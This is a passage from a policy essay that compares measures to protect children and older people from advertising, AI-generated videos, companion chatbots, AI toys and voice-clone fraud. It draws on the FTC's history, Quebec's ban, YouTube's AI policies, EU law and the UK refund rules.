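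The rules on sugary food had a different problem, because a ban based on the risk of tooth decay might have stopped adverts for raisins while allowing them for fizzy drinks. Decay depends on how sticky a food is and how often people eat it, as well as on its sugar.

Political pressure on the FTC makes it harder to know how much weight to give the staff's conclusion. The Washington Post accused the agency of trying to become "a great national nanny". In 1980 Congress let the agency's funding lapse, which shut it down briefly, and passed a law that stopped it from basing any such rule on the argument that advertising to children is unfair. The following year, the staff reported that there appeared to be no workable solutions "at the present time". The audience figures are convincing, but an agency that Congress had just punished had little reason to look hard for a rule that could work despite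 them.

Beales thinks the FTC should concentrate on practices that parents can't control, such as adverts that misrepresent a toy. In one case a television advert showed a ballerina doll pirouetting unaided, which the real doll couldn't do. The FTC judged such adverts from the viewpoint of a child in the target age group. Beales argues that parents can deal with ordinary adverts themselves, and by 2004 they could use DVDs and video recorders to do so. But this argument applies rather poorly to a sponsored video in a personalised feed, because a parent may never see it and may not recognise it as an advert.

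The audience problem is also smaller online. A television channel shows everybody the same adverts, while YouTube builds a separate feed for each viewer and asks uploaders whether their videos are made for children. A rule could therefore apply to a five-year-old's feed without affecting an adult's. It would still miss many young children who watch on a parent's account.

An American ban would be harder to defend in court now than in 1978, because the Supreme Court has since strengthened the protection of advertising as speech. In 2001 it struck down a Massachusetts ban on outdoor tobacco adverts within 1,000 feet of schools and playgrounds, because the ban also kept truthful information from adults.

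### Quebec's ban

Quebec has banned commercial advertising aimed at children under 13 since 1980. To decide whether an advert is aimed at children, authorities look at what the product is, how the advert presents it, and when and where it appears, rather than relying on a single audience figure. A toy advert during a cartoon breaks the law even if plenty of adults are watching.

The age limit also removes much of the American difficulty, because if a rule covers nine-year-olds as well as five-year-olds, it doesn't matter that they watch the same programmes. But the law then also shields many children who already understand what adverts are for. That may be justified, since it is doubtful how well understanding protects children, but the justification is weaker than the one for protecting children who can't understand at all.

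The toy company Irwin Toy challenged the ban, and in 1989 the Supreme Court of Canada upheld it by three votes to two. The majority called television advertising directed at young children "per se manipulative". It based its finding that they can't evaluate adverts partly on the FTC staff's 1981 report, which had ended the American proposal.

In *Fast-Food Consumption and the Ban on Advertising Targeting Children* (2011), Tirtha Dhar and Kathy Baylis used household spending surveys from 1984 to 1992 to estimate how Quebec's ban affected fast-food purchases. French-speaking children in Quebec mostly watched local channels, which were subject to the ban. English-speaking children could more easily watch channels from Ontario and the United States, which were not. They compared French-speaking with English-speaking households, families with children with childless households, and Quebec with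 Ontario. A gap that appears only among French-speaking Quebec families with children is more likely to come from the ban than from French-Canadian tastes in food.

The ban made a household an estimated 13% less likely to buy fast food in a given week. Households that did buy it spent about as much as before. Across the province, fast food spending fell by an estimated US$88 million a year.

The main weakness is that the surveys began four years after the ban. Dhar and Baylis couldn't see what families bought before it, so the result depends on whether the comparison groups would otherwise have behaved alike. French-speaking parents might, for example, have had stricter ideas than English-speaking parents about what children should eat, and comparing childless households wouldn't reveal that difference. The study also measured spending on fast food, not diet or health. Many things affect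 weight, so the ban could have reduced fast-food purchases even though childhood obesity rose in Quebec too, as opponents of bans point out.

Marvin Goldberg's 1990 study of Montreal children is closer to the toy video. English-speaking children, who watched more American commercial television than French-speaking children, recognised more of the toys on sale and had more children's cereals at home. Here too, the effect of television is hard to separate from that of culture, but the results are in the same direction.

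Dhar and Baylis concluded that bans can work if media markets don't overlap. Online they overlap almost completely. A Quebec child can watch a toy video from a channel in Texas as easily as one from Montreal, and the province would have to enforce its law against a foreign company or get YouTube to enforce it. So the Quebec result is good evidence that fewer adverts lead to fewer purchases, but weaker evidence that one province or country could achieve this today.

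### Keeping adverts apart from entertainment

In 2023 the FTC's staff returned to the subject with a milder proposal, in a paper called *Protecting Kids from Stealth Advertising in Digital Media* that followed a workshop the year before. According to the FTC's summary, the paper's first recommendation is that companies should clearly separate adverts from children's entertainment and educational content, and use formatting, visual cues and spoken cues to show that an advert is coming.

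The staff also recommended spoken and written notices at the moment a product appears, an icon for paid content, education for children and adults, and parental controls that limit or block videos containing adverts. They thought it unreasonable to leave children's protection entirely to parents, who couldn't keep up with the technology even if they could watch everything their children watched. MediaPost's *FTC Recommends Format Changes, New Icons For Children's Advertising* reports that the staff doubted notices would be enough for younger children when the advert is part of the content.

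Separating adverts from programmes requires less understanding from a child than a notice does, but it still requires some. The experiments in which adverts shared characters or toys with the cartoons around them are reasonable evidence that separation helps children recognise adverts. There is much less evidence that it makes them want the advertised toys less.

Fairplay (2023) welcomed the FTC staff paper as "a major shift for the Commission". *No Silver Bullet*, a commentary by marketers' lawyers on JD Supra, called the advice "very circular" because the staff never defined blurred advertising. The term sometimes seemed to cover any advert a child sees, and sometimes only adverts that look exactly like the content around them. The recommendations are also not binding, as another commentary on JD Supra notes, although the FTC can still sue over unfair or deceptive adverts.

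The toy video shows why the definition matters. Its producers can't move the advert to a separate slot, because the whole video is the advert. Taken literally, the advice would stop anyone from publishing it as children's entertainment. YouTube Kids already bans sponsored videos, but the ban works only as well as the platform can identify which channels take payment.

### Not recommending or paying for AI-made videos

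A platform can also leave a video online but stop showing it to children who didn't ask for it. Fairplay bases its case for this on how much AI content children are shown. In its April 2026 press release, it cited a report that 40% of the videos YouTube recommended after popular preschool shows such as *Cocomelon* contained AI-generated content. The most-watched AI slop channels aimed at children had earned over $4.25 million a year.

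A label alone does not change how YouTube recommends a video or whether the video can earn money, according to YouTube's *Improving AI labels for viewers and creators* (2026) and its help page for uploaders, *Disclosing use of GenAI content*.

A sensible reason for this policy is that many channels would stop ticking the "AI" box if doing so lost them their audience, and YouTube would then have to rely on its own detection. But the policy also leaves it entirely to viewers to avoid AI videos. YouTube could reasonably make a different choice for children's videos, because children can't do this.

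YouTube's response so far has been partial. A spokesperson told Fortune that YouTube Kids limits AI-generated content to a small set of high-quality channels and lets parents block channels (Gioino, 2026, *AI ‘slop’ is flooding YouTube Kids*). The 15 channels The New York Times had named were not on YouTube Kids. Rachel Franz of Fairplay replied that YouTube acts mainly on channels journalists write about. She pointed to the 2017 "Elsagate" scandal, in which disturbing videos used characters such as Elsa and Peppa Pig to reach children. YouTube then removed 150,000 videos, so it can act on a large scale when it chooses to.

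YouTube has gone further by restricting which channels can earn money. In July 2026 it tightened its rules on "inauthentic content". Channels can no longer earn advertising income if they upload many low-quality, repetitive videos, mass-produce emotionally manipulative videos, or use AI characters to discuss sensitive subjects (TechNews 科技新報, *YouTube 嚴打「內容農場」！鎖定 AI 公式化與情緒操弄影片，收緊營利規則*, 2026). YouTube still allows the use of AI (Pal, *New YouTube guidelines are looking to end AI slop and clickbait traps*, 2026). In December it also stopped paying for AI-generated music, saying it wanted to connect fans with "high-quality music made by humans" (Hutchinson, *YouTube demonetizes AI-generated music*, 2026).

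Cutting off advertising income should discourage the channels that depend on it, which produce much of the slop for toddlers. It would do little about the sponsored toy video, because the toy company pays the channel directly. Stopping recommendations would affect both, since sponsors pay for views and most views on a feed come from recommendations.

These measures also affect people they weren't meant to target. *YouTube's AI slop purge is punishing the human creators* (Constantin, 2026) reports that YouTube closed 16 channels with a combined 4.7 billion views and began testing surveys that ask viewers to flag slop. Creators who don't appear on camera complained that the crackdown penalised them too. A rule for children's content would carry the same risk for small animators, whose work may look machine-made to a parent filling in a survey.

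Since 2025, the music streaming service Deezer has tagged tracks it detects as fully AI-generated and left them out of its automatic recommendations, but anyone can still search for and play them. This shows that a platform can keep AI content available without promoting it, though not that the same policy would benefit children.

China's regulations on algorithms forbid platforms from recommending material to minors that might lead them to copy unsafe behaviour or pick up bad habits, as Zhang (2026) explains in *规范AI动画生产，护佑儿童健康成长*, a newspaper commentary on AI-made cartoons. In July 2026 the government began a four-month campaign against harmful AI cartoons, including ones that parody classic characters or encourage children to strangle people, according to *La Administración del Ciberespacio de China eliminará los dibujos animados tóxicos* (2026).

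The figures from China measure effort more than protection. Xinhua's *China cracks down on AI misuse* (2026) reports that by early September a wider campaign against AI misuse had removed more than 5.61 million items and acted on over 49,000 accounts. These totals include false information and impersonation as well as content that harms minors. Zhang describes how cartoon makers got past the checks by opening with harmless pictures and hiding the harmful part in the middle. Children could also avoid the special mode for minors by using an app as a guest.

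### Filters that read the invisible marks

Platforms that won't block AI-generated videos for children could let parents block them. EU rules now require AI generators to put a machine-readable mark in what they produce. Software in a children's app could read the mark and skip the video before it started. The child would not need to understand anything, and the parent would only have to change a setting once. The filter would also catch the AI nursery rhyme and the cheese-selling mice, which the rules require to carry a mark but not a visible label.

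In November 2026, YouTube users couldn't filter videos by the platform's AI labels, according to *YouTube Won't Block AI Content, But You Can Try To Limit It* (Oisin, 2026). Oisin suggests turning off Shorts, paying for a subscription without adverts, or installing a browser extension such as ByeAI. Browser extensions don't work in the YouTube app on a tablet, where many small children watch.

YouTube already reads watermarks and metadata to apply AI labels automatically, and it makes the label permanent if the metadata shows that a video is entirely AI-generated. It could use the same signal to leave the video out of a child's feed.

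Other platforms have come closer with settings for adults. Pinterest added a setting in October 2025 to show fewer AI-generated pictures in some categories, and TikTok added a slider for AI videos a month later. Both reduce AI content without promising to remove it. According to Tubefilter's *TikTok's AI labels might not be effective*, TikTok has since joined the steering committee of C2PA, the industry group behind the most widely used standard for such metadata. No major children's video service appears to let parents block content marked as AI-generated.

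How well a filter works depends on how reliably AI-generated videos are marked. As a rough calculation, suppose a child's feed contains 100 videos, 40 of them AI-generated, as in the figure Fairplay cites. If a filter caught 61% of those 40, the share of marked test uploads that platforms labelled in the audit described earlier, it would remove about 24, and about 21% of the remaining videos would still be AI-generated. At the audit's lower rate of 33%, for deepfakes that experts had identified, the filter would remove about 13, and about 31% of the remaining videos would be AI-generated.

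That is still better than 40%, and the figures may rise now that the EU's deadline for marking output from older generators has passed. But people can remove metadata, sometimes just by recording the screen, and anyone who runs an open model on their own computer can turn the marking off. Parents who believe that the filter catches everything may also check less, a version of the implied authenticity effect in which the adult is misled.

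Default settings matter as well, because the parents with the least time are the least likely to change them. Fairplay wants the switch "off by default", presumably meaning that children see no AI videos unless a parent allows them. As with a ban, the main objection is that the use of AI is a poor guide to whether a video is good for children. A filter for paid content, which the FTC's staff also proposed, would suit the toy video better, but it would depend on channels admitting that they were paid.

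### What the EU already forbids

Two European prohibitions protect children whether or not they recognise persuasion. Under the Digital Services Act, online platforms may not show adverts based on profiling to users they are reasonably certain are minors. Profiling here means using personal data, such as what a child has watched, to choose the advert. The aim is to stop companies from finding the children most likely to want a particular toy.

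The profiling ban still lets a platform put a toy advert beside a toy video, because the platform is then matching the advert to the video and not to the child. Under the act, something is an advert only if the platform is paid to promote it. When the toy company pays the channel instead, the ban doesn't apply, and YouTube may use the child's viewing history to recommend the sponsored video. The act also doesn't oblige platforms to collect extra data to work out who is a minor, so a child on an adult's account can fall outside the ban.

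The United States has tried something similar. After a $170 million settlement with the FTC and the state of New York in 2019, YouTube stopped showing personalised adverts on videos made for children. Garrett Johnson and three colleagues, in *COPPAcalypse?*, found that the affected channels then produced about 13% less children's content and that their views fell by about 22%. They take this as a sign that the policy left children worse off, but that depends on what the children stopped watching. If Franz is right that only about 5% of YouTube's videos for under-eights are high-quality, most of the loss may not have mattered. However, the smaller channels suffered most, and some of them probably made good videos.

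The AI Act's ban on exploiting people's vulnerabilities due to age, disability, or social or economic situation has applied since February 2025. The maximum fine is €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover. The Commission's guidelines give the example of an AI toy that keeps a child playing by offering digital rewards for increasingly dangerous challenges, such as climbing furniture. They also mention AI that targets older people with deceptive personalised offers.

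The ban's weakness is that it applies only to significant harm. A toy advert does a little harm to each of many children, so it probably falls below the threshold, and few parents would complain about it.

### Companion chatbots and AI toys

Governments have been more willing to restrict the product itself when it is a companion chatbot. China's first regulations on AI companions ban romantic partners and virtual relatives for minors, according to Sixth Tone's *China Bans AI Romantic Partners, Virtual Relatives for Minors* (2026). Draft guidelines from September 2026 would go further, allowing under-16s to use social networks and AI services that might affect their thinking only through a special mode for minors, as *China drafts guidelines to strengthen online protection for minors* (2026) reports.

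Character.AI, an American companion app, stopped under-18s from holding open-ended conversations with its characters in November 2025, after families sued it. American lawmakers mostly want to regulate features. Colorado's HB 1263 bans points or rewards given at unpredictable intervals, which is how slot machines keep people playing. A Senate bill from Brian Schatz and Ted Cruz would require parental consent, let parents monitor conversations and forbid targeted adverts to minors, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Senate Introduces Bills Targeting Kids’ AI Safety and Literacy*. Another bill in Congress, John Curtis and Adam Schiff's *Safeguarding AI Features to Ensure Kids' Informed Digital Safety Act*, would add independent audits and stop companies from selling children's data. *Protecting Children from Manipulative AI Chatbots*, a tracker of state bills by the consumer group Public Citizen,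 shows that some have already failed, including an Alabama bill to protect minors from manipulative features.

The bans on targeted adverts may matter most for persuasion. In the ebook experiment, most adults didn't notice that a chatbot was steering them, and a child is unlikely to do better with an AI companion that recommends a game.

In *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn’t) Address Chatbot Safety for Children* (2026), the American technology think tank ITIF counts nearly 100 state bills on chatbots and considers many misguided because they rely on vague definitions of harm and on age checks, which inconvenience adults. It argues that what is addictive for one child may be valuable for another, so it would have companies build parental controls that can limit time, rewards and flattery.

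Children do differ, and a rule that cuts a lonely 14-year-old off from the only "person" they talk to could do harm, just as reminders could. But parental controls work only for children whose parents use them, and a child who confides in a chatbot because nobody at home is paying attention is the least likely to have such a parent. There is little evidence on how restrictions affect children's wellbeing. Character.AI's change would have been a good opportunity to study this.

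Toys are easier to restrict because they are made for children, so nobody has to check the user's age. In November 2025 researchers at the US PIRG Education Fund, a consumer group, reported that an AI teddy bear called Kumma had told them where to find knives and matches and had talked about sex in detail. The same month, Fairplay advised parents not to buy AI toys. Kumma's maker, FoloToy, withdrew the bear but soon began selling it again. The EU's new toy safety regulation will require manufacturers to consider the risks digital toys pose to children's mental health, but only from 2030.

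The case for restricting AI toys rests mainly on a few tests like this one. They show that some toys are unsafe, which is a reason for a safety standard, but they don't show that a well-made toy would harm a child. It is harder to decide whether a toy that seems to love its owner should be allowed to mention other toys in the range. Advertising law already covers this in principle, but to enforce it a regulator would have to find out what the toy had said.

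### Refunds for people whom fraudsters fool

The most direct protection for older people is reimbursement, which does not require them to recognise the fraud. If a grandmother in the United Kingdom transfers £5,000 in bail money to a fraudster who has cloned her grandson's voice, her bank probably has to refund her.

Since 7 October 2024 British payment firms have had to reimburse people who were tricked into sending money from one UK account to another, up to £85,000 per claim. The sending and receiving firms split the cost equally. Firms can deduct up to £100, and can refuse a claim if the customer was grossly negligent, for example by ignoring a specific warning. Neither exception applies if the customer was vulnerable in a way that affected their ability to protect themselves. Early dementia would count, though old age alone does not.

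The grandmother needs to understand only afterwards that she was cheated, and she will find out when she next speaks to her grandson. The rule also gives both banks a reason to prevent the fraud. Her bank may notice an unusual payment, and the other bank can look more closely at who opens an account.

In the first year of the scheme, firms returned more than 85% of the money lost in eligible cases. In 2023, when refunds were mostly voluntary, they returned about two-thirds, though the two figures cover slightly different cases. It is much less clear that fraud has fallen. According to UK Finance, the industry's trade body, total losses to these scams were about 12% higher in the first half of 2025 than a year earlier, despite fewer cases.

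Critics worry that people who expect a refund will be less careful. That risk seems small for a panicking grandmother, who isn't thinking about refund rules, and larger for someone offered an investment that promises 30% a year. Banks may also respond by delaying or blocking legitimate payments, which inconveniences everyone, especially older people who find it hard to argue with a call centre. Fraudsters can avoid the rule by asking for cash, gift cards, cryptocurrency or an international transfer. In the United States, callers who use the bail story often send a courier to collect cash, which banks would not have to refund under a rule like Britain's.

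The EU has agreed a narrower rule that will make payment firms refund people deceived by someone posing as their own bank, but it wouldn't cover a scammer posing as a grandson.

### Who has to know what

Protections that do not require a child to understand anything depend on a company finding out that the viewer is a child, that somebody paid for a video, or that AI made it. Most objections concern how well the company can do this and whom it inconveniences in the process. The table compares the measures. "Evidence" refers to whether a measure protects people, not whether it has been put into practice.

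| Measure | Who must act | What the child must understand | Evidence | Main objection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ban on advertising to children | Advertisers, broadcasters, platforms | Nothing | Moderate: fewer fast-food purchases in Quebec, without data from before the ban | Foreign channels get round it, and children's programmes lose income |
| Keeping adverts separate | Channels and platforms | That the separate part is an advert | Moderate for recognition, weak for wanting the product | Doesn't fit videos that are adverts from start to finish |
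| Not recommending AI videos, or not paying for them | Platforms | Nothing | Weak: little research on children | AI is a poor guide to quality, and human creators suffer too |
| Filtering by invisible marks | Generator companies and platforms, then parents | Nothing | Weak: hardly tried for children | Many videos have no readable mark |
| Ban on profiling-based adverts to minors | Platforms | Nothing | Weak for protection, better for the cost to channels | Doesn't cover sponsored videos |
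| Ban on AI that exploits age | AI companies | Nothing | Largely untested | Applies only to significant harm |
| Limits on companion chatbots and AI toys | AI companies, toy makers, shops | Nothing | Weak: mostly individual cases | Requires age checks for chatbots, and may isolate lonely children |
| Refunds for scam victims (mainly adults) | Banks and payment firms | Nothing, but the victim must realise afterwards | Strong for getting money back, weak for preventing fraud | Slower payments, and no cover for cash |
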